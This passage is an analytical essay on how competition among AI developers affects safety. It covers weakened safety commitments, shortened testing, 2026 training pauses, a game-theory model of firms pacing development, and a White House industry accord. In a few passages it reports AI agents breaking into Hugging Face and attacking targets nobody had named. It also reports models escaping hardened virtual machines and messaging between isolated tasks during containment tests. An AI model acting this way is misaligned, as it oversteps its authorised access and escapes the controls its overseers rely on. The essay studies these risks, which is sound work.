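The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, the case where safety is lowest in the models of Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic's first promise lasts only as long as its lead, much like the leader's choice in the version of their model where capabilities are public. The company also concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in.

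Anthropic openly named competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Firstpost quotes a company statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its post announcing the change: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the US government had turned away from safety and towards competitiveness, and some safeguards for later levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any company to build alone.

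A developer with no rivals would have had the same trouble with tests and security, but it could have kept the old rule and waited, because nobody would have overtaken it. So although Anthropic expected to have to stop for technical reasons, competition is why it wasn't willing to promise that it would. This is the best evidence in the record that competition has weakened a safety rule, but it concerns a promise about the future and doesn't show that Anthropic has removed any safeguard from a model.

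Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. Anthropic (2026) lists four revisions to the policy since February, the latest from July. In the first, Anthropic made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is much weaker than an obligation to pause.

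Anthropic has also set public safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met one of these almost three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. So safety work continued after Anthropic dropped the promise. But the company chose the goals itself, and this one didn't require it to hold back a model.

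In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, while still staying more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI. In 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach, although it began rewriting the framework that August.

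Two other developers wrote similar clauses before OpenAI did. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let it lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without them, and in February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its own precautions might depend on whether others took similar ones. Within about six months, three leading developers had adopted terms that could let them weaken their safeguards if a rival was careless. A promise to stay safer than the careless rival limits the damage less than it seems to, because if everyone needs only to be a little better than the worst, one reckless release could loosen the rules at all of them.

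### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine a new model, o3. Testers of GPT-4 had been given six months. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. One tester said it had taken two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. A year earlier, the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference.

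At least some of the reduction in testing time has an innocent explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a mixture of automated tests and deeper reviews, and automated tests can cover in a week what once took people much longer. Later models were also often improvements on ones that testers already knew. But automation doesn't explain why a company would set the launch date first and then fit the tests in before it. The accounts come from insiders and agree with each other, so they are reasonable evidence that commercial deadlines shortened testing. They are weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because a company without rivals would also like to sell its product sooner.

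One change at Anthropic shows how easily we could read competition into a decision. In October 2024 the company doubled the longest interval between its full rounds of testing, from three months to six. This looks like a relaxation, and Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late. It explained that the shorter interval had forced its staff to rush, at the expense of better tests. That explanation is plausible, and it contains no evidence of pressure from a rival.

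The other change looks worse. In May 2025, the same month it activated stricter safeguards for its most capable models, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. The alternative was presumably to spend longer on security before releasing the models. Delay puts a developer at a disadvantage in a race, but Anthropic did not give that as a reason for the change.

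### Computing power and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to align superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The automated safety researcher described earlier was this team's project. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing former staff and others close to the team, that the team had never received anything like the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

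The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only computing power "secured by then". If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023 would be about 0.3 per cent of what it had three years later. The company apparently didn't deliver even that. One likely cause is competition for customers, since chips were scarce and ChatGPT's success had created enormous demand for them. Another is conflict within the company's leadership. Sutskever had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and his team can't have been in a strong position after Altman returned.

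Later figures are hard to set beside this one, as the table shows.

| Date | Developer | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | 20% | Promised share of the computing power secured by that date |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | About 6% | Estimated share of research computing spent on safety in one week |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | About 20% | Computing overhead of new monitoring |
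| November 2026 | Anthropic | Over 100 people | Technical staff moving from building models to safety and security |

EconoTimes reported the 6 per cent estimate for Anthropic. We can't say whether it is high or low for the industry, or whether competition has pushed it down, because there is no comparable figure for a rival or an earlier year.

The third row instead gives the overhead of one safety measure, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced that summer. The 20 per cent figure comes from *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Dafoe's middle band for the cost of preventing catastrophe began at 10 per cent, so monitoring alone could put a developer in that band if the overhead applied to all its work. OpenAI accepted this overhead while it was almost level with Anthropic, which a model of pure racing wouldn't predict.

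Anthropic's staff moves also go against the racing prediction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards before it announced the transfer of more than 100 others. They include several senior leaders and come from the teams that build its models. A developer in a hurry would be least willing to move these people. However, part of their new work is to make the models harder to steal, which a company would want for its own benefit.

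### What people inside the companies say

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. In a post quoted in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

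By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left as well. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world, which suggests he meant what he wrote. But he had inside knowledge only of Anthropic, not of OpenAI. His charge is also about motive, and a researcher may see that a project is moving too fast without knowing why its managers won't slow it. Robinson's complaint may have little to do with rivals, since a company's safety culture can go wrong for many reasons. Public statements are also a skewed sample, because unhappy people leave and speak, while many of those who stay own shares and keep quiet. Hubinger's statement is in some ways the most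 useful, because he criticised his employer while still working there.

The companies' leaders don't really dispute that they feel competitive pressure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, told Mills that staff at the companies continually ask each other whether they should stop. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a New York legislator, criticizing the technology industry's long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

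On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". As The Next Web reported, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cite the February policy change. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the organisers, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

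A thousand signatures show how far Anthropic's reputation had fallen, but they aren't a thousand independent pieces of evidence, because most of the signatories have only public information. The accusation of racing is an inference from the company's behaviour. Anthropic's defence is that it has to be near the front to influence the other developers. Amodei repeated that defence twelve days later, while admitting to many mistakes. Nolan proposes a waiting period before a powerful new model can help build the next one, and presents it as an attempt to meet some of the critics' concerns.

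### Pauses in the middle of a race

Competition still leaves developers some choice about whether to stop, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In August, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, partly because agents in one of its security tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the pause to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

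OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time the company halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

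The work on containment addressed real weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Training a stronger model behind those barriers would have been unwise whatever the pace of development.

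OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The harm was probably modest, since the two pauses add up to less than four weeks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause, and revealed a few days later that it had an even stronger model. Both pauses also followed incidents. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm has to think about lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, so it might have stopped even if it cared only about money. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop briefly after something goes wrong without losing much ground, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would stop for months because of a warning.

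Anthropic's delay is a better test, because the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November it announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

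Anthropic's delay of its next model also has limits. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that smaller research projects will continue, and that Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all". Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

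Investors seemed not to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, whereas AI shares had fallen after September's calls for a slowdown. One morning's trading can't show that the market now rewards caution, and investors may have been more impressed by rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break some encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The discovery could also have given Anthropic another reason to tighten its security, whatever Amodei meant by the absence of an incident.

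Developers have also restricted models that were ready to sell. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities. A contributor to *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called this a very strong signal because Anthropic may have lost revenue and market share as a result. Another replied that it was a strong signal of what Anthropic believed, but that politicians would have dismissed it as arrogance or hype without other supporting evidence.

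### Whether careful developers pull the others up

Amodei has long argued that competition can improve safety, an idea he calls the "race to the top". A careful company publishes its methods for others to use. Its good practices also attract staff and customers, whom its competitors then want to win back. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

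Amodei admits that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races at once, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. If he is right that even the best practices are far from good enough, the safer practices don't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei also accepts. The recruiting story has a weakness too, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may give whatever answer they think the company wants.

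The scaling policy is the best test of the claim. Anthropic published it in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a similar framework that December, as did Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic counts this as a success, and the order of events supports that view. OpenAI's first version included a rule against further developing models that remained too dangerous after safeguards, so OpenAI copied a potentially expensive part of the idea.

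But others were also encouraging developers to adopt safety policies. The non-profit evaluator now called METR had helped devise such policies and promoted them across the industry. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul. Anthropic's example probably made it easier for other developers to agree, but we can't tell how much they would have done without it.

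The policies had a more lasting effect through the law. GovAI describes them as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, which now require developers to publish such frameworks. Because the rules bind every competitor, none can gain an advantage by ignoring them, and this part of the race to the top no longer depends on goodwill.

Safeguards against biological weapons are a less certain case. After Anthropic activated its filters in May 2025, some other companies introduced similar ones, and OpenAI strengthened its own protections that July. But by then OpenAI's models were approaching the danger threshold in its own framework, so it had a reason to act regardless of Anthropic. In late 2026, OpenAI followed Anthropic within weeks in adopting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with an employee's access, but a White House accord had urged similar steps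 in the meantime.

Developers copy weaker safety practices as well as stronger ones, and Anthropic isn't always the first to act. OpenAI paused its frontier training three months before Anthropic delayed its own. Clauses that let developers relax their safeguards if a rival is careless have also spread from one company to the next. A company well known for safety can make an exemption respectable as well as a safeguard. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it gave other developers an argument for never making that promise.

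### Different behaviour under similar pressure

Developers in the same market seem to differ in how careful they are, which suggests that competition alone does not determine their behavior. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives a rough comparison. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba all received grades in the D range.

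The large gap between xAI's grade and those of the top three is the most telling, because all four companies sell to much the same customers, hire from the same pool of researchers and operate under American law. Competition evidently leaves managers a good deal of choice about safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, stronger teams can put more into safety, while weaker ones take risks to catch up. That could also explain the low grades of developers that were behind, but it doesn't easily explain the grade of xAI, which had enormous computing power and capable models.

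The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that does good work in private will score badly, and one that writes good reports may score too well. The institute that publishes them wants AI development to slow down, and Tegmark, its president, later signed the statement against Anthropic. The panel also finished grading before most of the events of 2026, including the end of Anthropic's promise and both of OpenAI's pauses.

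The companies were most alike on existential safety, meaning their preparation for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people. None scored above a D, for the second edition in a row. Competition could explain this, since such work is expensive and brings in few customers. The difficulty of the problem could also explain it, because even a developer with no rivals and unlimited time might not know how to control a superintelligence.

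## When rivals could slow down together

Each pause in 2026 was one company's decision, and in Gan's model, restraint by a single developer achieves little. But companies can also watch each other and threaten to speed up again if a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether that threat could keep two profit-seeking firms at a safe pace without government help. They published the paper in late September 2026, twelve days after the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown.

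### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold is the highest capability that people can currently handle safely. It rises at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' full speed. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold takes two years to rise as much as a firm's capability does in one year at full speed.

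No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may happen at any time. The hazard can grow as that firm gets further ahead of safety, but the arithmetic is simplest if the hazard is a constant, λ.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability grows, and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's capability grows. Suppose α is 10 per cent a year and β is 6 per cent. A firm that races for a year while its rival stands still raises its profits by about 10 per cent. If both race, each gains only about 4 per cent (α − β).

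Now let the two firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both race from then on, their profits grow at α − β. Future profits count for less because they come later, which is the discount rate *r*, and because a disaster may have ended them by then, which is the hazard λ. An income that starts at 1 a year is worth 1 divided by the gap between the rate at which it loses value and the rate at which it grows, so joint racing is worth

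1 / [*r* + λ − (α − β)].

If both firms instead rise with the threshold, their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but they run no risk. Joint pacing is worth

1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 4 per cent, the cut-off is a hazard of 2 per cent a year. At a hazard of 3 per cent and a discount rate of 10 per cent, each firm's future is worth 12.5 times its current yearly profit if both pace, and 11.1 times if both race.

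### Why firms may race even when both would rather not

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises, or pause if they are already a little above it. A firm that is ahead may race on for a while, but if safety isn't too far behind, it then holds back until its rival catches up.

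If each firm can see the other's capabilities, the pacing strategies are an equilibrium whenever the hazard reaches the 2 per cent cut-off. A firm that advanced past the threshold would gain no lead, because its rival would follow at once, and both would be worse off racing than pacing.

That doesn't guarantee they will pace, because racing can be an equilibrium at the same hazard. For each unit of capability it gives up, a firm that holds back loses only α − β if its rival also holds back, but the full α if the rival races. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only for a firm that is ahead, and only if the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, or 5 per cent in this example. Between 2 and 5 per cent, each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

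The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example. Its last column gives the longest time firms could hide new systems from each other and still keep to a safe pace.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Stable when progress is visible | Longest concealment that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Racing only | None |
| 2.5% | Racing or pacing | 2.2 years |
| 3% | Racing or pacing | 4.8 years |
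| 4% | Racing or pacing | 12.5 years |
| 6% | Pacing only | Any length |

The top row is the most worrying for everyone outside the two firms. At a hazard of 1 per cent a year, both firms would still rather race, because they count only their own lost profits. That hazard adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a decade, roughly the lowest figure consistent with Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction.

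Fast growth makes this worse. If better models doubled both firms' profits every year, α − β would be about 69 per cent and the cut-off would rise to 35 per cent a year. Growth like that can't last, and the model can't represent a temporary boom, but this may help explain why a very profitable race is hard to stop. However, "disaster" here means anything that ends both firms' profits, including a smaller accident that leads governments to shut the industry down, so the hazard that matters to the firms may be higher than the risk of extinction.

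Faster safety progress makes it easier for rivals to slow down together. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cut-offs fall from 2 and 5 per cent to 1 and 2.5 per cent, because firms that follow the threshold have less growth to give up. But in Gan's model, better safety research leads racing developers to go a little faster. Both results could be true, since Gan's is about how developers behave once they are racing, and this one is about whether developers can stop racing.

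Whether firms pause also depends on how far ahead of safety they already are. A system above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so a long wait gives up growth without removing the risk. In the example with a 3 per cent hazard, two firms level with each other would wait up to about 2.6 years for safety to catch up, but would race if the wait had to be longer.

### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

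Real developers seldom know what their rivals' unreleased models can do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a system and releasing it, during which only its maker knows how capable it is. A firm can use the lag to race in secret. If the lag is two years and *g* is 0.5, the firm can gain a year's worth of top-speed progress over a rival that is keeping to the threshold. The rival may race once it finds out, but it can't close the gap.

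A longer lag makes cheating more profitable. The table allows long lags only because profits in the example grow slowly. If the same percentages applied to each month instead of each year, the longest lag at which pacing could hold at a 3 per cent hazard would be 4.8 months instead of 4.8 years. At hazards above 5 per cent, concealment no longer rules out pacing, because the extra danger outweighs any lead. But with any lag, two level firms can also get stuck racing, however high the hazard. If one slows down alone, the other still passes the threshold when it would have anyway, so the first loses profits and nobody becomes safer.

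The model probably understates the harm of secrecy. In the model, hidden AI systems are harmless until their makers release them, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Both firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is, whereas Anthropic has admitted that its own tests often can't show whether an AI system has passed a threshold. Two firms that disagree about the threshold may each think the other is cheating. The paper doesn't cover that case, or races among more than two firms.

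### Nine hours in September

The companies' staff asked for a slowdown before their employers did. According to Fudenberg and Koh, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a July 2026 open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development.

On 12 September Amodei published his essay on pacing, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had become much faster since about the summer. The second was that in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models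 of the time. Now he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. His proposal would let companies keep training models, but they would develop AI no faster than safety allows, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

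*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how quickly the other leaders joined in. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had agreed by evening. Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

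The leaders had political reasons to speak up. Congressional elections were 51 days away, some legislators wanted to act before then, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Agreeing also committed Hassabis to little, because he endorsed only a direction and said that the details still needed work.

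Statements like these could still have some effect. When racing and pacing are both stable, which one happens depends on what each company expects the others to do, and a public promise can change those expectations. But if the hazard to the companies' own profits is too low, each company has a reason to break its promise.

### The accord at the White House

Seventeen days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control.

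| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own controls | Monitor the abilities and alignment of models in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
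| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of these and make sure the company acts on them |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. For now it creates no legal duties or penalties and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president agreed and said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

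The four layers are sensible precautions, and a company that takes them seriously may find faults it would otherwise have missed. But they do little to change the race. The auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals learn nothing from them about how far the company has got. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and an American developer that left it would lose only some of its reputation. A company could also carry out every layer faithfully and slow down only to make repairs. The accord doesn't require companies to compare their progress or agree on a limit, though its regular meetings might one day let them do so.

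*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now taking responsibility for safety, and gave Trump the credit.

Two months later there was still no federal law on pacing, and Amodei's November essay only outlined what one might contain. He wants it to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside each company. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and pace frontier development as a whole. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued over harm it causes. Such a law would bind Google and xAI as firmly as Anthropic, unlike the accord.

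### Evaluators who could see both sides

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag, without waiting for a law, by having outside evaluators work inside companies. These evaluators can report on models before their release, so a firm that raced in secret would lose much of its head start. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and calls them the key to checking whether any company is keeping a promise to slow down.

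Both leading developers have since given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes employee-like access for six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

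These arrangements go further than the accord, but the evaluators' main job is to judge safety. To sustain a slowdown, a rival would need to know how capable the other's unreleased models are and how quickly they are improving. This is the information a company has the strongest commercial reasons to keep confidential, and a delay in publication brings back part of the lag. METR is unusually well placed to help because it works inside both companies. If both agreed, it could confirm that each was keeping to a common pace without revealing how either builds its models.

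Simply confirming that a rival has kept its promise might also be safer than publishing everything. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors may cut more corners when they learn that they are almost level, as Anthropic and OpenAI are. Confirmation would reassure a company without revealing how little extra effort would put it ahead. But evaluators in these two companies can't show either of them what Google, xAI or a developer in China is doing.

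### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Critics suspect that the leading companies want to slow down because they are winning. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei published his essay, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf also criticizes the race, calling the present contest for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst outcomes. He wants people other than Amodei to set the pace.

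On the evening of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in the companies' own favour. OpenAI's second pause and Anthropic's six-week delay partly meet his challenge, but both were short. His test is unfair to a company in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, because such a company would sincerely prefer that everyone slow down but would still lose by going first.

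Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its design. In the pacing strategy, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, so the leader gives up its lead. A limit on only the most capable models would therefore hold back Anthropic and OpenAI the most and help the companies behind them. Requiring expensive tests from every developer would have the opposite effect. Critics have good reason to look closely at any proposal from the leaders that burdens smaller competitors too.

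### What competition law allows

Competition law is a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown than to joint safety research, and the first lawsuit came within days. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. (SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.)

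AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", a business term for keeping competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), who distrust the companies for other reasons too, call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, although they want a structure for talks about safety.

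For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of competition experts whether such agreements need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber chose the experts and doesn't name them, so their answers are weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks, but their reasons are worth considering.

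An expert doubted that antitrust authorities are allowed to weigh safety against a loss of competition at all, and cited the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that 1978 case, engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Companies that agreed to slow AI down would make a very similar argument.

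Miller, a competition lawyer, is more optimistic. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he thinks that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, though that room does not necessarily extend to an agreement to limit the pace of AI development.

The companies could avoid much of the legal problem by making no agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm just watches the other and responds. American law generally punishes agreements, not companies that independently do the same thing, but the line is hard to draw when chief executives publicly endorse the same slowdown on the same day. A limit on the pace of development set by Congress would be safer for the companies, since they would only have to obey it. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this solution because the expert believed developers had already proved that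 they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe.

### Rivals abroad and unchanged spending

Even a law would bind only the companies within its jurisdiction. Berkowitz points out that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart in September, and Sacks and others argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because slowing more would let those rivals pull ahead. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also argues the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

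In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader slows down, then resumes racing once a rival that never stops racing has caught up. The leader gains a short period of safety but ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced throughout. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the leader's slowdown leads to lasting safety. A leader that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces can use some of its lead to gain time, as Amodei proposes, but it needs some sign of cooperation before it gives up the rest.

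The companies' spending also seems hard to reconcile with a slowdown. On the day of the accord, according to Basu, OpenAI announced a range of more independent AI products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, reported the day before, set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5 per cent of American output in 2027, so a slowdown that hurt these companies could hurt the whole economy. Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares, saying safety decisions had to come first, but the company kept raising money privately.

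A company can buy chips to serve customers or do safety research rather than to race, but the chips also increase how fast it could race if it changed its mind. If full speed doubled in Fudenberg and Koh's model while safety advanced no faster than before, the hazard needed to make pacing worthwhile would rise from 2 to 6 per cent a year in the example.

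## Competition between states

Congress could limit OpenAI and Google with the same law, but no authority stands above the United States and China. If either country breaks an agreement to slow down, the other can only retaliate or speed up as well. Governments also want military superiority, which they can't divide the way companies can divide profits. And they see less of each other's work than American AI companies do, because researchers often move between those companies.

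Poor information matters more when the rivals have armies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count or measure than missiles. Two governments may disagree about which is stronger, and one may not know that a hidden cyberattack has already weakened its forces. Both could then go to war expecting to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI might help a state find its enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles. Even a false belief that this had happened could make a nuclear power quicker to fire.

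Governments have knowingly given up safety for military strength before. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded, so that they could act even if they couldn't reach him. He knew that a subordinate might do something foolish and start a nuclear war.

### When a state deploys before it is ready

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives Eisenhower's decision as one example of the trade-off it models. Two states are learning about a risky technology. There are three levels of knowledge, and in each period each state has some chance of reaching the next level. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can use it without risk of disaster. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins,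 −1 if there is a disaster, and −*e* if its rival wins, where *e* is the enmity of the earlier models.

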